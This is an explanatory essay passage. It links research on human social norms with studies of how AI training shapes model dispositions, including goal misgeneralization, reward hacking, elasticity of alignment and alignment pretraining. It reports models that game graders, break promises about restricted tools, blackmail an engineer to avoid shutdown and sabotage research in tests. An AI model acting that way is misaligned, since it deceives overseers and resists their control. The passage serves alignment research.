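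The difference in employment was too small to distinguish from chance. The increase in interviews was statistically significant, but it amounts to about 11 wives compared with 2. The later figures also come from the husbands, and men who had learned that their neighbours approved may have been more willing to admit that their wives were looking for work.

The information seems to have worked by correcting men's mistaken beliefs about their group's support. Sign-ups rose from 21% to 34% among men who had not overestimated that support, but did not rise among those who had. However, the second group was small, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

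Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own opinions again, so some may have changed their minds. But most already approved, and the effect was just as large among those men. The experiment therefore mainly changed what the men did and what they believed about other people. Those beliefs changed only partly. Months after learning that nearly nine in ten of their group approved, the men guessed that only 57% of their neighbours did. They may have partly forgotten, or thought their group was unusual.

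The men could also have been hiding their disapproval from the researchers. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 men across the country. Some saw a list of policies and said only how many they supported. Comparing the counts for lists with and without women's work gave an estimate of 80% approval, almost the same as the 82% who approved when asked directly.

Silence probably kept the mistake going. Men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives misjudged others badly, while those who often discussed it made only small errors. As in the trust trap, people lacked the evidence that would have corrected them, but here a poll could supply it without anyone having to make a risky deal.

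Information also changed women's own choices. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between a day of interviewing from home and better-paid interviewing in shopping malls. Some were first told that 82% of young married men approved of women working outside the home. About 33% of them chose the malls, compared with 18% of the others.

A later survey of students at a university in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working. The pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family. Correcting people's beliefs about how many others think women should be allowed to work may therefore do little for a couple who are worried about their children.

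### What separates success from backlash

Three factors might explain why some of these attempts worked and others backfired: whether the norm still served a purpose, whether people had misjudged what others believed, and whether the change felt like an attack on their group. Only the Riyadh study measured any of them directly, so most of the entries below are judgements.

| Attempt | Did the norm still serve a purpose? | Had people misjudged others? | Did it feel like an attack? | Result |
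|---|---|---|---|---|
| German ban | Yes, it tied children to family and church | Unknown | Very probably | Stronger German identity |
| Equal rights amendments | Perhaps, for some men | Unknown | Probably, to opponents | Men's views moved against equality |
| Chinese textbooks | Little practical purpose | Unknown | Probably not | Several views moved as intended |
| Pensions | Much less than before | Unknown | No | Custom weakened |
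| Riyadh | It protected men's reputations, or so they thought | Yes | No | More wives looked for work |

Loss of purpose best explains the effect of pensions. Giuliano gives another example, from Nigeria, where some families practised female genital cutting mainly to prevent sex before marriage. The practice declined substantially as mobile internet spread and the stigma around premarital sex faded.

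Removing a norm's purpose may change the norm quickly only if people know what the purpose was. Parents know that they will need support in old age, but the people who boiled maize with ash did not know that it prevented pellagra. A norm that still has a use should be hard to remove, but that alone doesn't explain why German identity grew stronger or why men turned against equality.

A single statistic could change conduct in Riyadh because men had misjudged how many other men approved of women working. Publishing such a figure works only where most people already privately reject the norm. If only 30% of the men had approved, it might have strengthened the norm.

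The two cases of backlash are best explained by people feeling attacked. Ohio and Indiana singled out one ethnic group's language during a wave of violence against that group, and the equal rights amendments declared many men's view of women wrong. Pensions involved no criticism of anyone, and the men in Riyadh learned what their own neighbours thought. Giuliano likewise concludes that attempts to change norms can backfire when people see them as a threat to their group's identity.

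Even so, a threat to identity doesn't always produce a backlash. French schools also pushed out regional languages, and France became more uniform. The outcome may depend on whether parents have the means to resist, as German Lutherans did with their churches and Sunday schools. Nobody asked German-American parents in 1919 how they felt about the ban, so the role of resentment is an inference.

The successes also look smaller when measured by changes in values instead of conduct. Pensions removed a reason to follow a custom, and the Riyadh experiment let men act on a view most of them already held. Only the Chinese study found that an intervention had moved people's own opinions in the intended direction, and it tracked those people for just a few years. Attempts to correct AI models may likewise improve their conduct without changing the underlying disposition.

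Over longer periods, a change in conduct may alter values too. Giuliano cites research by Schulz and co-authors on the medieval Western Church's ban on marriage between cousins, which broke up extended kin groups. Over centuries, people in the affected areas became more individualistic. Wheaton finds that attitudes move against new laws, while Giuliano holds that most of the laws in this literature had their intended effects. Both can be true, because parents can resist a law's message while their children grow up in a society that the law has changed.

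## A game agent that pursues the wrong goal when the coin moves

Researchers can choose the conditions that form an AI model's dispositions, whereas they can't rerun the history that formed a human norm. Koch, Langosco and colleagues did this with simple video games in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the first clear laboratory demonstration of what they called goal misgeneralization in a later version of the paper.

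In the best known of these games, CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network on 100,000 levels over 200 million time steps. They rewarded the agent only for collecting the coin, which was always at the far right. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

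The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, so its success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent collected the coin in 59% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved right, jumping now and then, collected it in 55.5%. The small difference probably came from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the coin was in plain view behind the agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

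Slightly varying the coin's position during training made this failure much less common. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Even 2% cut the rate at which agents ran to the end without the coin to roughly a third. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect coins anywhere.

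### Why the reward could not choose

While the coin lay at the end of every level, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. The reward was correct, but it did not distinguish between the two goals. Which one the agent learned therefore depended on the learning method's inductive biases, its tendencies to learn some solutions rather than others. Koch and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to learn a stand-in for the intended goal if the stand-in is simpler, easier to predict or rewarded more often along the way. Moving right is simpler than recognising a coin and steering towards it.

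Suppose a coin is worth 1. A coin-seeker always gets it, and an end-runner gets it whenever it lies at the end. The table shows their average rewards as the share of training levels with the coin elsewhere varies, since those levels separate the two goals. The last column assumes the end-runner also bumps into 55% of the moved coins, about the same share as the crude program did.

| Levels that separate the goals | Coin-seeker | End-runner that misses every moved coin | End-runner that hits 55% of them by accident |
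|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.991 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.775 |

At 0% the two goals earn exactly the same reward, so even a slight bias toward one decides which the agent learns. At 50% the end-runner does so much worse that training should reject it. The result at 2% depends on how precise the training is. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) model imprecise training as a process that accepts any agent whose average reward is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. They prove that such training can accept an agent with the wrong goal if the share of separating levels is no greater than ε. With a tolerance of 0.03, an end-runner could pass at 2% but not at 50%. The real CoinRun agents improved greatly at 2%, so their training evidently responded to a difference in average reward of only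 0.01 or 0.02.

A network's preferences are hard to predict. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their own mazes. They gave each object a score for each agent, based on some of the agent's choices between unfamiliar pairs of objects. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 90% of the remaining pairs, so an agent can have consistent preferences that nobody trained it to have.

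"Go to the end" only roughly describes the CoinRun agent's goal. When Koch and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Neither this part nor the part that chooses actions had learned to value the coin, since the first had learned to value the wall and the second to move right.

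An agent can also learn a stand-in for the intended goal when the two don't match perfectly in training. In another of their games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, which used up one key each. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key, much as people whose ancestors had little food overeat when food is plentiful.

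### A language model that answers A

CoinRun is an old experiment with a small network, but the same thing can happen to language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train ten small and medium-sized models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics questions. The correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled.

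The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right, about the same as guessing. A copy trained on shuffled answers chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems despite receiving the same ambiguous reward. Size alone did not prevent this shift, however, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model largely switched to choosing A.

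Some models still worked out the correct number but chose A anyway. When another language model judged Qwen2.5-3B's answers, it found this in 66% of them, while a check that only compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one found it in 19%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both methods found almost none in the copy trained on shuffled answers.

The habit also spread to other subjects. Mishra and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to choose between honest work and something harmful. It chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that was option A, and never when it was option B. A tester who tried only the version with the harmful option as A might have concluded the model had acquired bad values, when it had only learned to prefer a letter. This was one question asked many times, so it shows that such a mistake is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

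### Moving the coin on purpose

Developers could remedy this by including training situations that separate the intended goal from its stand-ins, but they may not know what the stand-ins are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose searching for these situations automatically. A second program chooses levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, a shortfall known as regret. If the agent ignores the coin, this program keeps choosing levels with the coin away from the end. In the example above, the share of separating levels would rise from 2% towards 100%, and the end-runner could no longer pass.

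An ideal version of this method provably prevents goal misgeneralization if developers can generate the separating levels and reward the right behaviour in them. In tests with a simulated mouse looking for cheese, the existing versions resisted the problem better than ordinary training but still sometimes failed, partly because the second program doesn't always find the worst levels.

Armstrong and colleagues instead asked a person to identify the intended goal. Their agent looked at 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and produced two guesses about what the reward had been for. The person only had to pick the right one from a pair of pictures. After further training on that guess, the agent collected 72% of the moved coins, compared with 59% for the standard agent. A cautious version that pursued both guesses, with no human help, collected 65%. The method is proprietary, and the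 test covered only one game.

### When the stand-in is the grader's approval

Moving the coin won't help if the stand-in is the reward itself. A model may learn to do whatever it predicts its grader, the process that scores its answers, will reward. If the developer changes what earns a reward, this model changes its behavior to match. Every training situation then belongs in the 0% row of the table, because a model that pursues what the developer intends and one that pursues a high score behave identically as long as the grader scores correctly.

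OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research developed a way to tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. For the second copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure is

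grader gap = (how often the first copy writes in style f, which it believes the grader prefers) − (how often the second copy writes in style f, which it believes users prefer).

If the first copy uses the style 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The two preferences must conflict because, if the documents mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might infer that users liked the same style and adopt it for their sake. The researchers put the information in training documents because a model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

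They applied this method to several versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When they set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more obedient in general.

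The method also worked on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but only 9% if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version also broke the promise about 87% of the time without any documents, so the documents had not taught it to lie, but they made it more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

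Deliberately training a model to cheat on tests should make it more sensitive to the grader, and in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, this training raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller change in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

None of the o3 versions had received safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaved. The tests also mostly involved coding, where models get a lot of reinforcement learning and encounter many obvious graders. But the rise during training is worrying, because it suggests that a model can come to behave well only as long as it believes good behaviour is rewarded.

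A mathematical result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points to the same difficulty. When an AI system answers questions about things its developers can't observe, no training method that depends only on the system's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that says what evaluators would accept can give the same answers in training as one that reports its own beliefs. Training might still produce an honest system, and the proof doesn't rule out methods that examine what happens inside the network.

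### Fixed weights in a changing world

Human values can change whenever people learn something new or pass their values on. A trained network's parameters, or weights, change only when someone trains it further, and until then its disposition stays the same. The CoinRun agent could run past any number of coins without becoming more likely to stop for one. Unlike people in the trust trap, it constantly meets evidence that could correct it, but it can't learn from that evidence without further training.

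The agent's disposition stays the same, but it suits the world less well as the world changes. In a hypothetical game, every coin starts at the end of its level, and each year the coin moves elsewhere in another tenth of the levels. If the agent collects every coin at the end and 59% of the others, its success rate falls by about four points a year, from 100% to 59% after ten years. The speed of this decline depends on how fast the world changes, so nobody can predict it by studying the agent alone.

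A language model with fixed weights can still change its behavior in response to new information in its prompt or in notes from earlier work. A reward-seeking model, for example, might act differently as soon as it learned that nobody was grading it. Retraining can change the model's underlying disposition, though Brown and Young found that preferences from a first stage of training often survived a second.

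In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should choose a model's ethical principles partly by how well the resulting behaviour carries over to unfamiliar cases, since developers can't foresee every situation the model will meet. The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to be helpful but not safe, and gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned copies of it on answers that followed one of four sets of principles, based on good consequences, moral duties, virtuous character or subordination to humans.

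Some copies of the model were trained on many kinds of harmful request, and others only on harassment or only on illegal acts. The narrow training carried over surprisingly well to other dangers. On a test that covered many of them, even the worst narrowly trained copy gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. So a disposition can also spread beyond the conditions that formed it in a way developers want.

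The principles that worked best in familiar situations did not always work best in unfamiliar ones. After broad training, the copy based on virtue was safest, and those based on consequences and duties were about equal. After training only on harassment, the copy based on consequences was safest. On requests for misinformation, the copy based on consequences did as well as the other two after broad training, but worse after narrow training that left misinformation out.

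These results support testing a model on kinds of situations left out of its training, because a test that resembles the training can't show how far a good disposition extends beyond it. The reversals don't show that one set of principles is best, and they come from a small model. The researchers also created the unfamiliar situations by leaving topics out of training, which may be a poor imitation of years of change in the world.

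## Values planted early in language model training

Developers train language models in several stages before releasing them, and researchers disagree about how much of an early disposition survives. Some results suggest that later stages only mask the tendencies pretraining leaves. In other experiments, a few later examples outweighed a great deal of earlier text.

### The elasticity claim

Developers align a model with far less text than they use to pretrain it. Ji, Wang and colleagues argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that this imbalance makes alignment fragile. Their paper, which appeared at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2025, introduced the term "elasticity" for a fine-tuned model's tendency to drift back towards its pretraining behaviour.

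Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a tool for compressing text. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because it can encode likely text in fewer symbols. Training on several datasets amounts to finding one code that works for all of them. Since the model's capacity is limited, the best code overall fits the largest dataset most closely. The researchers compare this to a region that invests in its big city before its villages.

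The theorem concerns a model that learns from a very large dataset (the pretraining text), a much smaller one (the alignment examples) and a third that is smaller still (some later fine-tuning). As the third dataset grows, the model fits both of the others less well. But its fit to the alignment examples worsens faster, and the ratio between the two speeds is roughly the ratio between the sizes of the two datasets. In symbols,

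F ∝ |D| · ΔKL

Here D is either the pretraining text or the alignment examples, and |D| is its size. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the model's output differs from the text in D, and is zero when they match exactly. ΔKL is the change in KL from later fine-tuning. F, the strength of the disturbance, is the same for both datasets, so the smaller dataset must have the larger ΔKL. Similarly, when two springs are joined end to end, the same force stretches the weaker one further.

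Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 3 trillion tokens and aligns it on 30 million, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. The alignment examples give a polite answer 90% of the time, and so does the model. Later fine-tuning lowers the model's rate to 80%. Its divergence from the alignment examples rises from 0 to 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), about 0.044. By the formula, its divergence from the pretraining text changes by only 0.044 ÷ 100,000, or 0.00000044. So fine-tuning that noticeably weakens the alignment would have almost no effect on how well the model predicts ordinary text. The theorem gives only the rough scale of the ratio, not exact values like these.

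It also pools the datasets, as if the model learned from all of them together. On this account, pretraining outweighs later training because its dataset is larger, not because it comes first.

Ji and colleagues tested whether it is easier to train a model back towards its original behaviour than further away from it. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters) and saved three snapshots of each along the way. They then trained later snapshots to imitate earlier ones, and earlier snapshots to imitate later ones. Training back towards the original model produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on a set of general instructions, the error was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different texts, and one set may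 have been easier to predict.

In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and measured how often the models continued a review positively. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster at first before the decline levelled off. The initial drop was also faster in larger versions of Qwen (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (2 to 3 trillion tokens).

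If this trend continued, the largest models would be the most elastic, but these experiments can't show that it does. All the models were small and date from 2023 or 2024. The theorem also assumes that the texts in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items account for most of the total. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their theory. They also did not follow any model through all of pretraining and alignment.

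### A pull in both directions

The film-review results have another possible explanation. If a model almost always writes positive reviews, its share of positive reviews has more room to drop, whatever it learned in pretraining. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) developed a theory in which the pull on a model depends on its current behaviour, not on the amount of pretraining.

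Let s be the share of a model's answers that are good. In the simplest version of the theory, which looks at a single token of the answer, a small step of supervised fine-tuning changes s in proportion to

s(1 − s) × [drive − sG + (1 − s)B]

The drive is positive if the new training examples resemble the model's good answers more than its bad ones. G measures how narrow the good answers are. It is the chance that two good answers picked at random have the same token at that point. B is the same measure for bad answers.

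Suppose 90% of a model's answers are good, G and B are both 0.1, and the new examples favour neither side, so the drive is zero. The bracket is then −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, and the good behaviour weakens. If only 10% of the answers are good, the bracket is +0.08, and the bad behaviour weakens at the same speed. Now suppose the model has learned to begin every good answer with one stock phrase, so G is 1. If 90% of the answers are good, the bracket is now −0.89, and the good behaviour weakens about 11 times as fast as before.

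Experiments on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters matched these predictions. Models that had learned broadly harmful behaviour lost most of it after a few steps of training on harmless answers. Models that had learned safe behaviour from varied examples kept it longer than those that had learned it from a fixed template. Later training can therefore weaken bad values as well as good ones, and developers can make values more stable by varying the training examples.

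A disposition can also leave a trace after it fades. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on film reviews of one sentiment, then on the opposite sentiment until their scores were back near the starting point, then on the first sentiment again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned that sentiment, although their scores before relearning were about the same. Elasticity alone doesn't predict this. A model may therefore pass every test for a bad disposition and still relearn it quickly. But the theory covers only short periods of supervised fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues could not directly measure the forces it describes in a real language model.

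### Writing about AI in the pretraining text

If dispositions from pretraining last, developers could instill good ones during that stage. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) proposed rewriting the whole pretraining text as the experiences of a single narrator, who would learn values along with facts. For example, the model would learn from an account of someone reading *Moby Dick* instead of from the bare text. They expected this to make a model's skills much harder to separate from its values, but reported no experiments.

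*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller change. Web text often discusses AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to predict this text might act the same way when someone addresses it as an AI. The researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text per model. The models differed only in what the text said about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the training text was invented news articles, research papers, stories and other documents in which an AI faced a serious choice and behaved either well or badly.

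The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of these scenarios. The other 1,503, which came from textbooks, had no matching documents.

| What the model learned from | Misaligned choices in scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices in the other scenarios |
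|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples of AI behavior worked better than removing the discussion of AI. One reason may be that many of these examples describe an AI that considers a harmful option and rejects it, so the model learns what the danger is and how to respond, whereas removing the discussion teaches it neither.

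All four models then went through identical post-training, which began with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and continued with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had learned from good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the one that had learned from ordinary text did so 34% of the time. The gap between them was 36 percentage points before post-training and 25 after, a retention rate of about 0.7. That figure is rough because the earlier test did not include the same instruction.

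The post-training also did little to challenge the planted disposition. Its safety examples mostly concerned users who ask for dangerous or offensive material, not AI systems that deceive people or seek power. It didn't include the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that is now standard at the leading companies. After post-training, the model that had learned from documents about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the one that had learned from ordinary text, which a simple theory of persistence can't explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

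The planted values survived some further fine-tuning on harmless material, but they did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, because each took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. They also tested the models' stated choices rather than their actions.

### The same documents in a larger model

Two months later, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an attempt to repeat the result under more realistic conditions. The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. After ordinary pretraining, they trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens). They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI and gave a third no extra documents. All three then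 went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training so it would not hide the documents' effect.

On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the three copies came out in the expected order, although the differences were smaller than in the original study. They were smaller still for the scenarios from textbooks. In more realistic tests, the order broke down:

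- **Conversations.** On five of seven tests, the copy with good examples and the copy with bad ones scored about the same. The good examples led to better behaviour on a test of blackmail, but the bad ones did on a test of concern for human wellbeing. Both copies did at least as well as the one with no documents.
- **Tasks the model carried out itself.** These included coding problems that a model could solve only by cheating. On average, the three copies were indistinguishable.

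The planted values seem to have survived reinforcement learning, but they had little influence outside the kind of question used to teach them. On the scenarios closest to the documents, the scores of the copy with good examples stayed level or fell only slightly as reinforcement learning went on. In conversation, behaviour improved on nearly every test, whichever documents a copy had learned from.

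OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent for a model, which then learns good behaviour faster from later training. That would explain why both sets of documents helped in conversation, and would fit Tice and colleagues' odd finding that bad examples led to a better model after post-training. But the documents may also have made the models better at recognising tests, which OpenAI did not check. OpenAI has since also tried to instil beneficial traits through reinforcement learning itself.

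Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic had more success in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They trained a model on documents about the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe Claude's intended character, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in a fictional test where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. The stories were not about blackmail or similar dilemmas, so the effect extended well beyond the content of the training material.

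Kutasov and colleagues believe the original fault came from pretraining. The safety training for Claude 4, an earlier family of models, consisted almost entirely of conversations, but the blackmail test requires a model to act on its own with software tools. Without relevant safety training, they argue, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and does what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test on sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. This suggests that the safety training had tied good behaviour to the character called Claude and had changed the model's general expectations about AI less.

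Kutasov and colleagues describe a different kind of persistence from elasticity. In their account, the old behaviour was never removed, and it appears in situations that later training did not cover. Elasticity, in Ji and colleagues' theory, means that a model returns to its old behaviour because someone trains it further.

### When later training concerns the same subject

How much of a planted value survives may depend on the training that follows. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 3,000 invented texts showing compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as answering questions and summarising text, and another on 5,000 coding examples. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning on 1,500 examples of each kind. Another language model scored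 each copy's compassion on 30 questions in English.

| Later training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on coding | 65.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on helpfulness | 35.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on coding | 30.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness | 15.4% |

The small rise after fine-tuning on coding could easily be chance, so the coding training left the value roughly unchanged. One question came from a farmer who wanted to control wild horses. The copy fine-tuned on helpfulness recommended shooting them and building fences, and estimated the price. The copy fine-tuned on coding listed shooting as the most effective option, but it also mentioned the ethical problems and described fertility control and rehoming.

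Seawell and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that advice on everyday problems draws on the same parts of a model as compassion does, so training on one disturbs the other, while coding draws mostly on different parts. They did not look inside the models to check. Helpfulness training changed more than the model's English phrasing. It also lowered the model's score on questions in other languages from 38.6% to 22.9%, although all the later training was in English. Fine-tuning on coding instead raised that score to 48.6%.

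Poor data could also explain part of the drop. The helpfulness examples came from a dataset with known errors, and the copy trained on them scored only 22% on control questions, compared with 56% for the original, so it may have become worse at answering questions in general. Reinforcement learning with a different helpfulness dataset gave the same ranking, which weakens that explanation, but the researchers used different scoring programs for helpfulness and coding, which may account for some of the difference. Reinforcement learning on coding also halved the compassion score, so coding can damage the value too. Without a third subject for comparison, such as mathematics, it is hard to tell whether helpfulness training does unusually large damage or coding training unusually little.

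The effect on general moral reasoning is less certain. In one run of 67 English questions, the copy fine-tuned on coding beat the copy fine-tuned on helpfulness by 25.5 points. In another run, which also included Hindi and Malay questions, its lead on the same English questions was only 2.8 points.

### How quickly fine-tuning sets a model's opinions

Supervised fine-tuning can also set values that nobody intended to teach. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

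The researchers fine-tuned the models on one of two popular datasets, both meant to teach them to follow instructions. WildChat consists of real conversations with an older model, GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and about 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Alpaca is a set of artificial examples in which 67% of the relevant answers were supportive. Training on WildChat passed on GPT-3.5's neutrality, raising the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Alpaca raised that probability by 1 point and the probability of a supportive answer by 15. With WildChat, the share of neutral answers neared its peak within the first 9% of training steps.

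Preference training then changed these opinions much less, because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets usually expressed similar values and differed in style or length. The opinions could still change. When Bhatia and colleagues trained models on 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, the result depended on the training method. PPO, a widely used method, penalises a model for moving away from its fine-tuned behaviour, and it left opinions on immigration almost unchanged. DPO, which learns directly from the pairs without a separate scoring model, raised support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers supported it. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because the fine-tuned model had rarely given such answers.

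"Little change" is also relative, since even with a standard dataset, one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. And stated political opinions may be easier to change than a disposition that affects what a model does.

Google DeepMind reported a similar pattern in 2026 for far larger models. Its interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the released ones, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. Both sets of models scored much the same on moral dilemmas, on refusing harmful requests and on cheating in a coding task. The team had not expected this and warned that it may not hold for other companies' models. The comparison also doesn't show how much pretraining contributed and how much fine-tuning did.

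These findings are compatible with elasticity only if a pretrained model's opinions on such topics are weak. Under Ji and colleagues' theory, a model should resist new opinions and drift back toward its old ones, but Bhatia and colleagues found that models adopted new opinions early and mostly kept them. A simple explanation is that little in the later training contradicted them.

### Why the experiments disagree

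The amount of planted text may affect whether the values last. OpenAI suggests that the 340 million tokens it used may have been too few. But when Tice and colleagues added only 500 million tokens at the very end of pretraining, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they spread 5.5 billion tokens throughout pretraining. In their shipping game, Baines and colleagues varied midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and found that the content of the later fine-tuning mattered more. The 164 contrary examples that overturned 190 million tokens of midtraining contained fewer than 100,000 tokens in total.

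The planted documents' share of the training text may still matter more than their amount. In Tice and colleagues' late version, the added documents made up about 0.09% of all the text. If OpenAI's model had learned from 10 trillion tokens in pretraining, its documents would have been only 0.003%. This would fit the theory of elasticity, in which the larger dataset prevails. The theory has more trouble explaining the shipping game. The 164 examples pulled a model back from fair rules towards profit, a motive that pretraining probably favours. But when the researchers reversed the roles, 164 examples of rule-following cut profit-seeking from 92% to 46% in a model that had learned to seek profit. A pull towards pretraining may explain why the drop was smaller in this direction, but not why it happened at all.

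Timing matters less than the term "early values" suggests. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, documents added late in training had a larger effect than documents spread throughout when measured before post-training, but a slightly smaller one afterwards. *Alignment midtraining for animals* suggests that what a model learns last may be more prominent in its memory, but also that values mixed in from the start may have more effect. With only one model of each kind, a difference of 2 points could be chance. None of these models went through long reinforcement learning, so values planted earlier may still turn out to last longer under it.

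Overlap between old and new subjects is a better-supported explanation. Helpfulness training damaged compassion more than coding training did, and the examples that overturned the rules in the shipping game were about the same choice as the rules. The values that Tice and colleagues planted lasted through post-training that mostly dealt with other risks. Overlap would also explain why the values OpenAI planted survived training on mathematics and code when the questions were close to the documents. It doesn't explain why those values had so little effect in conversation or on practical tasks.

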